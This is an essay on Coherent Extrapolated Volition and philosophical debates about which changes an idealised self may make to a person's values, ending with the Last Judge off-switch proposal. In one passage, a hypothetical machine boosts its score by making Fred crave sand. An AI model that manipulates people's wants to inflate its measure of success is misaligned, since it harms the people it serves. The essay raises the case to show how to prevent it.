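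Growing up is the most familiar example. An eight-year-old girl may sincerely plan to live in a tree and never marry, and nobody thinks the woman she becomes has to follow the plan. Adults overrule children partly because they expect the children to agree later. But people often approve of whatever formed them, including a narrow or cruel upbringing, just as Fred approves of the drug once it has made him fond of empty boxes.

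A reader of *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrated this problem by imagining a utopia for dogs. Its designers would remove the idea of a dominance hierarchy from the dogs' minds and teach them more complex pleasures, although actual dogs want to be the alpha and gorge on raw meat. The reader thought the dogs probably wouldn't complain afterward. Another reader warned against equating what someone "would not complain about after the fact" with what they would willingly choose.

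This also bears on Yudkowsky's open question of whether today's Fred would recognise any of the Freds who had learned enough to write the code for an AI. He would surely recognise their faces and probably their jokes, but he couldn't understand anything they said about the code. Most importantly, he needs to decide whether he accepts any of them as entitled to answer on his behalf.

Fred would find it easier to understand the later Freds if he changed in small steps. After one year of study he could explain himself to today's Fred, after two years to the Fred who had studied for one, and so on. Each Fred might readily accept the next, but today's Fred might still not accept the tenth, because acceptance, like connectedness, can be lost over a series of steps. Today's Fred would be bound to accept the tenth only if Fred agreed at some point to trust his successor's judgement about whom to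 trust next.

How a person's concerns change as he learns also matters. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a hunter who wants to feed his tribe, learns a great deal, and ends up wanting to eliminate poverty in a country he had never heard of. The author asks how much of the original wanting is left. Arguably, his concern for hungry people has survived and widened. The tribe, which now gets a smaller share of his attention, might say that it has lost him. Both descriptions seem accurate, but neither settles whether the educated hunter may decide for the uneducated one.

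### Whether an adviser has to be the same person

One can challenge the first premise without claiming that anyone ceases to exist. Rosati (1995) argues in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* that what is good for a person has to connect with what that person cares about, and that the wishes of a fully informed self may not. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. To grasp how much it hurts, her fully informed self would have to empathise with the friends. If she has little empathy, she may not care what that self wishes. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary self, obsessed with chocolate, wants her to order a pie.

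Rosati states the required connection in a strong and a weaker form, which Shemmer (2011) sets out in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. In the strong form, learning that you would want something for yourself if fully informed must move you somewhat, even if the thing itself does not. In the weaker form, you must at least care that the thing would concern you under ideal conditions. A person might believe that she would want something if fully informed and still be unmoved, because she thinks the informed self is "not really her".

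That sounds like Marta's objection, but Rosati does not require the informed self to be the same person in the ordinary sense. It can have authority so long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for a better-informed view. Fred wonders where the diamond is, and an informed Fred can tell him. Marta's informed self also addresses her concerns if she lies awake wondering whether anybody hears her prayers, but if she has never wondered, it may be answering a question that only other people have asked.

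The obvious reply to the first premise is that good advice often comes from somebody else. No patient thinks less of a diagnosis because a doctor made it. Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their ideal advisers wanted for them. Some surely would, just as they care what a trusted doctor says.

But a patient relies on the doctor's good will as well as her knowledge, and an informed self may lack that good will. In Shemmer's example, John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. This wish tells us only about John, not about what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, if an informed self wanted leisure for itself and hard work for the actual person, this would show only a perverse wish to see him suffer.

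According to Shemmer, theorists overlook this because they expect people to feel some good will towards themselves. The first premise is therefore half right. It matters that the adviser is me, because that gives us a reason to hope the adviser is on my side. Simply requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make a definition of a person's good circular, because being benevolent means promoting that person's good. The requirement is harmless if the adviser only has to discover the person's good, not define it. A kind stranger would then do as well as a kind Marta, if he knew as much about her.

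The good will also becomes less certain the more the extrapolation changes someone. Rosati worries that the process changes a personality so much that nobody can be sure the result has no repugnant traits. Like Sobel, she argues that nobody could be fully informed about very different lives. As Norlin explains it, choosing liquorice ice cream over peach does not alter anyone's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity means cultivating some sensibilities or suppressing them. An adviser able to appreciate both lives fully would be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference.

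Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. If Rosati is right, though, the most completely informed Marta would not be any particular person, which is a worse problem for the proposal than if she were a different person.

Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, so they can't properly address what kind of person she should be. Her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by treating personal ideals as part of the motivational system. This works well for Fred, whose hope of hating nobody would then enter the procedure along with his hatred of Steve. It helps Marta less, since her ideal is to trust a god and the procedure may end her belief that the god exists.

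### Advice and imposition

In Shemmer's example, an informed self goes through a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require, and then wants his actual self to convert. Converting would be unreasonable for the actual self, even after hearing what the informed self wants. Shemmer argues that this limits what the informed self can justifiably want for him.

This rule protects an atheist from an adviser who happened to find religion, and it protects Marta from one who merely drifted away from it. It wouldn't protect her from an adviser who had discovered that there is no god, because that information would rule out her belief. But it might still leave her free to keep the fast and the songs, since a person can keep both while knowing that there is no god.

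Shemmer adds, as a minimal condition of autonomy, that the adviser must be able in principle to justify the advice to the actual person. She need not follow the justification herself if somebody she reasonably trusts could. Advice that fails this test "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". Advice from a distant idealised self might often fail it. The condition also does not specify when trust is reasonable. Marta trusts her priest, but the atheist visitor would say that she should trust an astronomer instead.

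Berlin's warning against coercing people in the name of their "real" selves applies even when the changed person giving the advice is clearly still the person being advised. If Marta refuses an operation at thirty but would be glad of it at sixty, a surgeon who operates on her at thirty still acts without her consent.

Someone can also have the authority to speak for a person without being that person. If Marta asks her brother to sell her boat while she is away, he may accept a price that she would have turned down, but he still speaks for her because she asked him to.

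So the claim that an altered Marta is a different person neither establishes Marta's objection nor is needed for it. She can restate the argument without it:

1. Other people may act in my name, in matters that are mine to decide, only on the word of someone I have authorised or for reasons that they could justify to me.
2. I have not authorised my idealised self, and some of its reasons may be ones that nobody could justify to me.
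3. Where that is so, other people may not act on its answer in my name, however accurately they have worked it out.

This version of the objection holds even if the idealised self is Marta, is wise, and is the best available evidence about her good. Her point is that a hypothetical want, even if it counts for something, doesn't replace her agreement. Enoch raises a separate doubt about whether such a want counts for anything.

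In an online discussion of CEV, one participant asked another how he would respond if a brain scan indicated that, deep inside, he preferred the destruction of all life. The second participant could distrust the scan without a theory of personal identity. He could ask what had led the extrapolated version of him to that view, and reject the answer if neither he nor anyone he had reason to trust could find a good reason in it.

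Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He says he does not accept new parts of himself blindly, and that he may have "light" in him that he does not yet realise but "would acknowledge if shown". He can imagine handing the world over to a volition that nobody now understands, but he would want a comprehensible reason: "Otherwise it is hard for me to remember why I care." However, he also says that a person's immediate decision carries only some weight in the extrapolation, and that a future self's predictable horror may outweigh it. A person's decision can therefore be outweighed without that person acknowledging anything new in themselves.

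He has a good reason for not letting present refusals settle everything. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists, he supposes, would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolition itself if it led to this. Their horror would have given them no right to prevent those marriages. Marta's case differs because she is deciding about her own fast, while they would have been deciding about other people's marriages. Under the restated objection, she can refuse to have other people end the fast in her name, but she can't refuse on behalf of her neighbours or her descendants. A machine acting for humanity would mostly decide matters that affect many people at once, where one person's refusal can't be enough.

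Fred's position differs from Marta's because nobody has yet asked him anything about artificial intelligence that he could refuse. He might be willing to authorise a changed version of himself that he would not recognise. Islanders sometimes send a nephew away to school and tell him to decide about the boats when he gets back. They can't predict what he will think by then, and some families regret it, but the nephew has their authority because they gave it to him.

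## What the extrapolation should hold fixed

A family that sends a nephew away to school accepts that he may come back with opinions it didn't expect, but it doesn't accept everything that could happen to him there. If he returns with a good argument for selling the family's boats, the family should probably listen. If he wants to sell them because a rival boat owner drugged him until he hated boats, his new opinion may be just as sincere, but the family never meant to be bound by it.

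Fred and Marta need a similar limit on what an extrapolation may do to them. Without one, "what Fred would want" covers whatever any treatment could make him want. The limit could go in at least five places:

- The starting mind: however a person changes, the question stays tied to the mind they have now.
- Basic wants: the extrapolation may change what a person knows and how well they reason, but not what they want for its own sake.
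- Acceptance now: it may make any change that the present person would accept if someone explained it.
- Approval later: it may make any change that the person approves of afterwards.
- An endorsed process: it may make any change that comes about in a way the person endorses.

### The pill and the present mind

Arbital gives the example of someone considering a pill that makes people believe murder is right. He reasons that the pill will make him murder twelve-year-olds but will also make those murders right, so it is a great pill to take. This is plainly bad reasoning, but a theory that ties rightness to what people would want may have trouble explaining why. If everyone took the pill, murder might seem to become right, just as the price of fish would fall if a pill made everyone hate fish.

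Yudkowsky's answer appears in his 2008 posts on metaethics, including *The Meaning of Right*, and Arbital has a later version. He holds that when a person says "right", the word refers to the result of extrapolating the mind that person has at that moment. Suppose Fred cuts a stick to his own height. You can find the stick's length by measuring Fred, but the stick stays the same length if he grows afterwards. Similarly, you could find out what is right by studying Fred's present mind, but it wouldn't follow that changing his mind would change what is right.

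Let E be the extrapolation, m₀ Fred's mind today and m₁ his mind after the pill. Fred now uses "right" to mean E(m₀). After the pill he will pursue E(m₁), which is wrong by the standard he uses today. He has to decide today, by that standard, so he should not take the pill.

Tying the question to the present mind also removes a reason for tampering with it. Suppose a machine scores its work by multiplying how strongly Fred wants something by how much of it he gets. He wants smoked eel with a strength of 2, and the machine can find ten eels, which scores 20. If it instead made him crave sand with a strength of 9 and gave him a thousand handfuls, it would score 9,000. But if the machine has to use the wants Fred had before it altered him, the sand scores nothing.

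This answer is limited because it fixes the meaning of "right" only for one person at one moment. After the pill, Fred will mean E(m₁) by the word and can say that his former self was the one doing wrong. Nothing in the theory would persuade him otherwise, and Arbital acknowledges that a valid moral argument may leave some minds unmoved. It also says that it is unlikely that every human being embodies the same moral questions, so Fred and Marta may not be asking the same thing when they argue about what is right.

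A more practical difficulty is that someone may already have tampered with the starting mind. If Fred's enemies slipped him the pill last spring, m₀ is the mind that resulted, and holding it fixed preserves the changes they made. Even when the starting mind is Fred's own, E has to change it, and knowing the starting point doesn't tell us which changes E may make.

### Keeping the basic wants

The extrapolation could hold fixed whatever Fred wants for its own sake. It may let him learn where the diamond is and spend a year thinking about how to get it, but it may not change his liking for diamonds. This rule excludes the pill, which adds a want without adding any information.

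It also assumes that somebody can tell Fred's basic wants from his beliefs. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a LessWrong post about what people would want if they could know everything and rewrite themselves, argued that wants which look basic often rest on beliefs. When someone asked him how to tell which wants are basic, he said he didn't know and wasn't sure the question was well formed. In his first example, you stop wanting to go to a Chinese restaurant when you learn that it is closed, and nobody calls this a change in your values. But your liking for the food isn't basic either, because one bout of food poisoning can end it.

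The same commenter once hurt his foot so badly playing football that he thought he had broken it, and he asked himself why he minded. He traced his wish not to be in pain to a wish not to have broken his foot, and that to a wish not to have tripped. There he stopped minding, because he believed that people sometimes trip. He says he would have started minding again if there had been a drug that made such mistakes a tenth as common. The point where his wants seemed to end therefore depended on what he believed anyone could have done to prevent the fall.

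The post's author answered that some wants do vary independently of information. Most people find beer and blue cheese terrible at first, and some who persist come to enjoy them. A person who never persisted and a person who did can both be content, and he saw no strong reason for the first to become like the second. If he is right, there are wants of this kind for the rule to protect.

But the rule then protects too much. It holds fixed Fred's dislike of beer, his liking for diamonds and his hatred of Steve, even though he hopes to be rid of the hatred. Once he sees that hatred is his motive, his principle against killing out of hatred may stop him from killing Steve, but every later version of him would still hate Steve. People who want to outgrow some of their basic wants have reason to look for a different limit.

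### Acceptance now and approval later

Limiting the extrapolation to changes Fred would accept if told about them keeps it close to ordinary consent. This is roughly what Yudkowsky means by a short distance. This limit suits a human helper, who can check a guess by explaining it to Fred and hearing his answer.

The condition "if told" is difficult to apply because it leaves open how long the telling may last. In five minutes, nobody could get Fred to accept that he hates Steve, or get people to accept most of the moral lessons they are later glad to have learned. If the telling may last ten years, it amounts to an education, and by the time Fred accepts the change, it has made him a different person from the one whose acceptance was supposed to matter.

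The rule must also specify whether Fred accepts the change as a whole or one step at a time. Two people in the LessWrong discussion mentioned Scott Alexander's Murder-Gandhi, a thought experiment in which Gandhi can take pills that each make him slightly more willing to kill, in exchange for a reward that seems worth it. If each pill removes 1% of his remaining reluctance, about half is left after 69 pills and about 5% after 300. Before taking any pills, Gandhi would refuse to become the man who has taken 300, but at each step he may accept the next one.

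Participants proposed safeguards for a person in this position. One was to make every major change a trial, after which the old self returns, reads a record of what the changed self thought, and decides whether to make the change again. Short trials would catch a blunder before it did much damage, and long ones would show slow drift. Another was to keep a copy of roughly the original person, whom any later self would have to convince. The post's author liked this idea but worried that a later self who was much more intelligent and also evil might be very convincing. Both safeguards leave the first-day Gandhi in charge, so his mistakes also remain unless he is willing to be persuaded.

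Others would let the later self decide. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* asks whether someone deciding about parenthood should go by the values they have now or the ones they will have when they live with the result. There is a case for the later values. The later self is the one who will get up at night with the child, and devoted parents who never wanted children seem to have learned something about their lives. Fred's horror at his old wish to kill Steve likewise looks like moral progress.

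Later approval alone, however, can't test whether the pill was an improvement, because the person who has taken it approves of having taken it. The murderer is glad that he no longer has his old scruples. The LessWrong discussion includes a harmless example of the same problem. With enough control over his own mind, the post's writer says, he could give himself a sexual fetish for triangles, hang paintings of triangles all over his palace, and probably be happy that he did. Choosing among possible changes by how much the later person approves favours whichever change produces the most approval, whether or not it is an improvement.

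The commenter with the injured foot doubted that such tastes would last. After his first dose of a prescribed opioid, he could think of little else for a month, but when he tried it again he didn't enjoy it. He expected the triangles to become boring in the same way. One could therefore count only approval that survives long experience. This would exclude some cases, but a competent pill designer would make the effect permanent, so the approval would last for life.

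Requiring Fred's approval both before and after a change blocks the pill, since he would refuse it beforehand. But he would also refuse to lose his hatred of Steve, so the combined rule allows no more moral growth than requiring prior approval alone.

### A process the person endorses

The family objects to how the drugged nephew came to dislike boats. They might have accepted the same dislike if he had acquired it by studying shipwrecks. This suggests judging a change by how it happened.

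*Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), by the philosopher John Christman, uses a person's history in this way to define autonomy. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person paid attention to how it was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their reflection has to be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have interfered with their ability to reflect. By this standard, the citizens of *Brave New World* may lack autonomy even though they love their lives, if their conditioning left them unable to examine it.

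Christman asked whether a desire someone already has is their own, but the idea also applies to desires that an extrapolation would add. Fred can endorse coming to love a daughter by living with her, even though he cannot imagine the love, and object to getting the same feeling from a pill. The idea also covers tampering that has already happened, at least when Fred would have resisted it. But the result depends on when he reviews the history. Before the pill he would resist, but afterwards he could read a full account of what it did to him, reason about it perfectly well and have no complaint.

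Yudkowsky's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" applies a similar idea in advance, by checking which desires Fred wants to count. Fred's wish not to act from hatred can then exclude the hatred without anyone else having to decide that hatred is bad.

But Fred's views about good processes may be mistaken too. If the procedure uses his present views, and he has learned to trust only his elders, he will endorse only what they approve. If it uses the views he would have after some improvement, someone has to say what kind of improvement, and Fred might be mistaken about that as well. Each answer needs a further process to justify it.

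Yudkowsky handles this as he handles wisdom in the "flongy" argument, by starting with the present self and repeating the question until the answer stops changing. Fred would start with a modest process, such as learning some facts and thinking for a year, then choose the next process, and continue until he chose the one he had just been through.

The steps may never end. A year alone might convince Fred that he should have talked things over with other people, and a year of talking might convince him that they had swayed him and that he should have thought alone. He would then alternate forever. If the first order of evaluation fails, Yudkowsky would let the procedure try a second, and give up if that fails too, because "it looks like humankind doesn't want anything". He allows only two orders so that nobody can keep trying new ones until they get a result they like.

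The table compares the four rules that say which changes an extrapolation may make.

| Rule | Fred's boxes | Fred and Steve | Marta, who won't give up her god | The pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep basic wants | Allows the correction | Keeps the hatred, though seeing his motive may stop the killing | Removes a false belief, but has no clear answer if believing is itself a basic want | Blocks it |
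| Acceptance now | Allows the correction | Blocks the change, because he thinks he is protecting people | Blocks the change | Blocks it |
| Approval later | Allows the correction | Allows him to lose his hatred, or his conscience | Allows her to lose her faith, or to become more devout | Allows it |
| An endorsed process | Allows the correction | Allows him to lose his hatred if he wants it left out | Depends on which ways of finding out about the god she accepts | Blocks it, unless he endorses such pills |

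All four rules handle the boxes, so we can't use that case to choose among them. The endorsed process does best on the other cases, though partly because it leaves the hard ones to Fred and Marta. If Marta accepts only revelation as a way to learn about her god, a machine's evidence will not change her mind. If she also accepts ordinary testimony about what the sea does when nobody fasts, she has accepted, perhaps without noticing, a method that might end her faith.

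### Choosing without an idealised self to ask

Suppose several processes are steady in Yudkowsky's sense. After years of argument Fred would choose argument again, and after years of prayer he would choose prayer again, but the two processes would lead him to different conclusions about the inheritance of land. Fred can't settle the matter by asking what his idealised self would choose, because he has two idealised selves and picking which one to ask would already decide the answer.

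In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) concludes that, in situations like this generally, a person cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions. At some point they have to create themselves, often here and now. On this view, no idealising procedure has special authority for Fred, and the actual Fred has to choose among them with whatever wisdom he has.

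This need not mean that any choice is acceptable, even the pill. Fred can choose badly by his own standards, for instance by picking prayer because it flatters him while believing that flattery is a poor reason. But he can't avoid relying on his own judgement by deferring to a better judge. Where the procedures agree, he doesn't need to choose between them. Argument and prayer, for example, would both keep him from drinking the bleach.

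Carlsmith's conclusion is a more serious problem for Arbital's theory of rightness than for Yudkowsky's proposal about what a machine should do. The theory requires a single E, so that "right" can refer to E(m₀). E includes the conditions we would endorse for telling valid arguments from other influences. But a person may endorse different conditions after different kinds of reflection, and if the actual person has to choose between them, "right" did not refer to any single thing before the choice. A defender could say that "right" is somewhat vague, as "bald" is, but still has clear cases. Murder would remain clearly wrong, but the theory would give less guidance about dividing land.

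The 2004 essay comes surprisingly close to Carlsmith's view. Yudkowsky thinks it "quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory" of what people should care about, so we will have to find the answer the hard way, "by making the decision". He warns that people who get used to consulting their volitions may one day ask a question and be told that they know no way to answer it except by consulting them. So he doesn't want a CEV to argue with people or even show them its reasoning, and he expects people's direct votes to replace the extrapolation as their decisions become wiser. He treats extrapolation as emergency help, and it would defeat the purpose if Fred stopped making up his own mind because a machine could predict what he would decide.

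### Change that should happen and change that should not

Preventing every change in values is as much a failure as allowing the pill. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a set of LessWrong posts, Nora Ammann argues that AI designers must make sure their systems neither change human values illegitimately nor "forestall legitimate cases of value change". The argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them seem unproblematic and others problematic, and AI systems can increasingly affect which changes take place.

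Ammann (2023) discusses the malleability of values in *1. Premise one*. A commenter thought polling people at various ages would settle whether their values change. It probably would, but it could not show which changes were legitimate. The nephew who studied shipwrecks and the nephew the rival drugged would give the pollster the same answer. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract that makes the same case as Ammann, treats malleability as part of a realistic understanding of values. If it is, we can't protect a person's values just by stopping them from changing.

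"Legitimate" is a useful word here because it describes how something came about, not whether it is correct. A foolish law may be legitimate if a parliament passed it properly, and a usurper's decree is illegitimate even if it is sensible. Similarly, if the sea god doesn't exist and someone secretly gives Marta a drug that makes her an atheist, she reaches a true belief by an illegitimate route. She could also reach a false belief legitimately, by listening carefully to honest people who happen to be wrong. An extrapolation designed only to make her beliefs more accurate would allow the drug.

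Ammann's requirement also shows why the rules in the table fail in different ways. Approval later lets illegitimate changes through, while acceptance now, and to a lesser extent the rule about basic wants, blocks legitimate ones. The requirement doesn't specify which changes are legitimate, and people who disagree about Marta's faith will probably disagree about that too. But it rules out the easy policy of freezing everyone's values as they are today, which can look like the cautious choice.

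### What a dictator would want

A LessWrong debate in spring 2026 shows how much a prediction about someone can depend on what the extrapolation holds fixed. It began when Habryka (2026) asked, in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, what Putin would do with the world if he were under no pressure to keep power, could make himself smarter and wiser, and could learn any fact he wanted. Habryka thinks Putin has done terrible things, but guesses that the result would still be a world full of flourishing people, and much better than an empty one.

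Habryka argues that autocrats do many cruel things because they would otherwise lose power, and the thought experiment removes that reason. He adds that they have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty that they share with most of humanity. He does not claim that all minds agree once they are wise enough, and he grants that a ruler might torment a few hated enemies for ever, which he calls "pretty bad". But he thinks very few people would go on to create new victims on a scale that outweighed the good.

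Some critics thought cruelty would survive extrapolation. One said that plenty of people enjoy tyranny for its own sake. The same critic suggested that a zealot who first wanted sinners in hell because he believed God did may now simply picture a just world that way, and so keep the want after losing the belief. Someone replied that even if cruelty were a normal part of human values, people might reliably discard it when they reflected. Another critic imagined a man who hated someone called Bob so much that, on noticing that reflection might soften his hatred, he would arrange to reflect only in ways that kept Bob in pain.

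Others doubted that such a ruler would reflect much. He could become more intelligent and better informed without examining his values. He might also lock those values in, since doing so would be rational by his current values. Habryka answered that a man who could live for centuries would have to make an effort to stay the same.

This disagreement is partly about Putin and partly about the procedure. The critics who expect him to lock in his values picture an extrapolation that keeps his basic wants. The man who hates Bob chooses his own process, as the rule about endorsed processes allows. Habryka pictures someone who keeps thinking and changing, with nothing in particular held fixed. Each prediction might be right about its own version of the extrapolation.

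*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka, uses Hitler as an example of how the result can depend on which improvement comes first. If Hitler gained perfect knowledge first, he might discover that the things he blamed on the Jews had other causes, and drop his hatred in embarrassment. If he gained control over his own mind first, he might realise that learning could change him, and make the hatred permanent before he learned anything. The author therefore prefers knowledge first, but points out that a person who reasons badly will misuse even perfect knowledge, and that improving someone's reasoning already modifies them.

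A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's procedure is supposed to consider every order and act only on what the results share. Differences in order would then widen the spread of results for Hitler without deciding the outcome. The commenter conceded that the 2004 essay doesn't explain how to weigh conflicting results.

Nobody in the discussion knows how common bad outcomes would be. The author guessed that between 5% and 50% of people would still value the suffering of others. One commenter thought that perhaps 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and about 10% of those who reach great power. Another thought fewer than 5% would want suffering on a large scale. These are impressions, and a range of 1% to 50% is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular person's extrapolation. It would be safer to limit what an extrapolated self can do, in case it is one of the bad ones.

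### Stopping, steering and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky limits what people's future selves may do according to how distant they are from people now. In his cheesecake example, future selves we couldn't understand may protect existing cheesecakes but not fill everyone's life with them. More generally, he wants the procedure to be conservative about saying yes and to "listen carefully for 'no'". Distance, spread and muddle should all weaken a later self's power to direct people much faster than its power to warn them.

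Suppose, for illustration, that each step away from the present Fred halves a later self's power to direct him but reduces its power to stop him by only a tenth. After five steps, the later self would have about 3% of the original power to direct him and 59% of the original power to stop him. It could keep the present Fred from killing Steve, but it could hardly make him take up a vocation he doesn't understand.

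This seems sensible because a mistaken prohibition usually removes one of Fred's options, while a mistaken instruction removes all but one. But a later self that may forbid enough things can still direct him. If Fred has twelve possible trades and the later self forbids eleven, it has chosen his trade. Yudkowsky's version allows for this, because the agreement it requires depends on how much of the future a decision rules out. In bits, the measure he applied to the programmers' three attempts, forbidding one of twelve equally likely trades takes log₂(12/11), or about 0.13, and forbidding eleven takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6. Forbidding eleven should therefore need nearly as strong a case as ordering Fred to make a particular trade.

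Besides those limits on the later selves, Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, a person living now who could stop the whole procedure. Before the machine acts, the Judge would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer with a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. Yudkowsky imagined choosing someone tolerant and broad-minded, because any much better future is bound to contain something that horrifies us. He was not sure his theory would require a Judge, and he thought one would be difficult to set up safely.

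The Judge may not ask for changes, because someone who could correct the outcome would be ruling the world. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The job would still be very hard. He imagines the Judge seeing a future with bereft parents and wise-sounding philosophical arguments for whatever happened to their children, and having to decide whether this is moral progress or a disaster. He says that if he predicted the answers to ten such questions, he would get some wrong.

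Arbital uses the ancient Greeks to illustrate the choice of whether to look at the outcome. If they look, they may reject a good future because it contains no glorious deaths in battle, but if they refuse on principle, they may miss a fault in the machine that turns their world into paperclips. One suggestion is to put the Judge in a room with explosives that go off if the Judge answers 0, so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no. Something in the outcome might also damage the mind of anyone who looks at it.

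Arbital also proposes giving a similar vote to idealised people. The machine would extrapolate everyone's volition, and then that of the project's contributors. These idealised contributors could only approve or reject the first result. If they rejected it, the machine would extrapolate humanity's volition again, leaving out any part of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had the power. The idealised contributors would vote on that result too, and a second rejection would shut the machine down. In the first vote, they would have to ignore the fallback and judge only whether the outcome was too horrible to allow, not whether they might get something they liked better.

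A vote by the contributors' idealised selves is less likely than a human Judge to reject the future because it lacks glorious deaths, since the voters have been through the extrapolation themselves. For the same reason, the vote gives less protection against a fault in the extrapolation. If the procedure has made everybody's idealised self indifferent to bereft parents, the voters will probably be indifferent too, and only an actual person would be shocked.

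Marta could ask for the same arrangement on a small scale. Before anyone acted on her idealised self's advice, somebody would show her the life it recommended, and she could take it or keep the one she has. Seeing that life would teach her more than hearing that a wiser Marta disagrees with her, and she could refuse it without proving the wiser Marta wrong. But if she could keep refusing and see a new life each time, she would be choosing the result herself, and would probably stop at the first life that included the fast. If she could refuse only once, she would have to decide whether losing the fast was bad enough to turn down everything else in that life.
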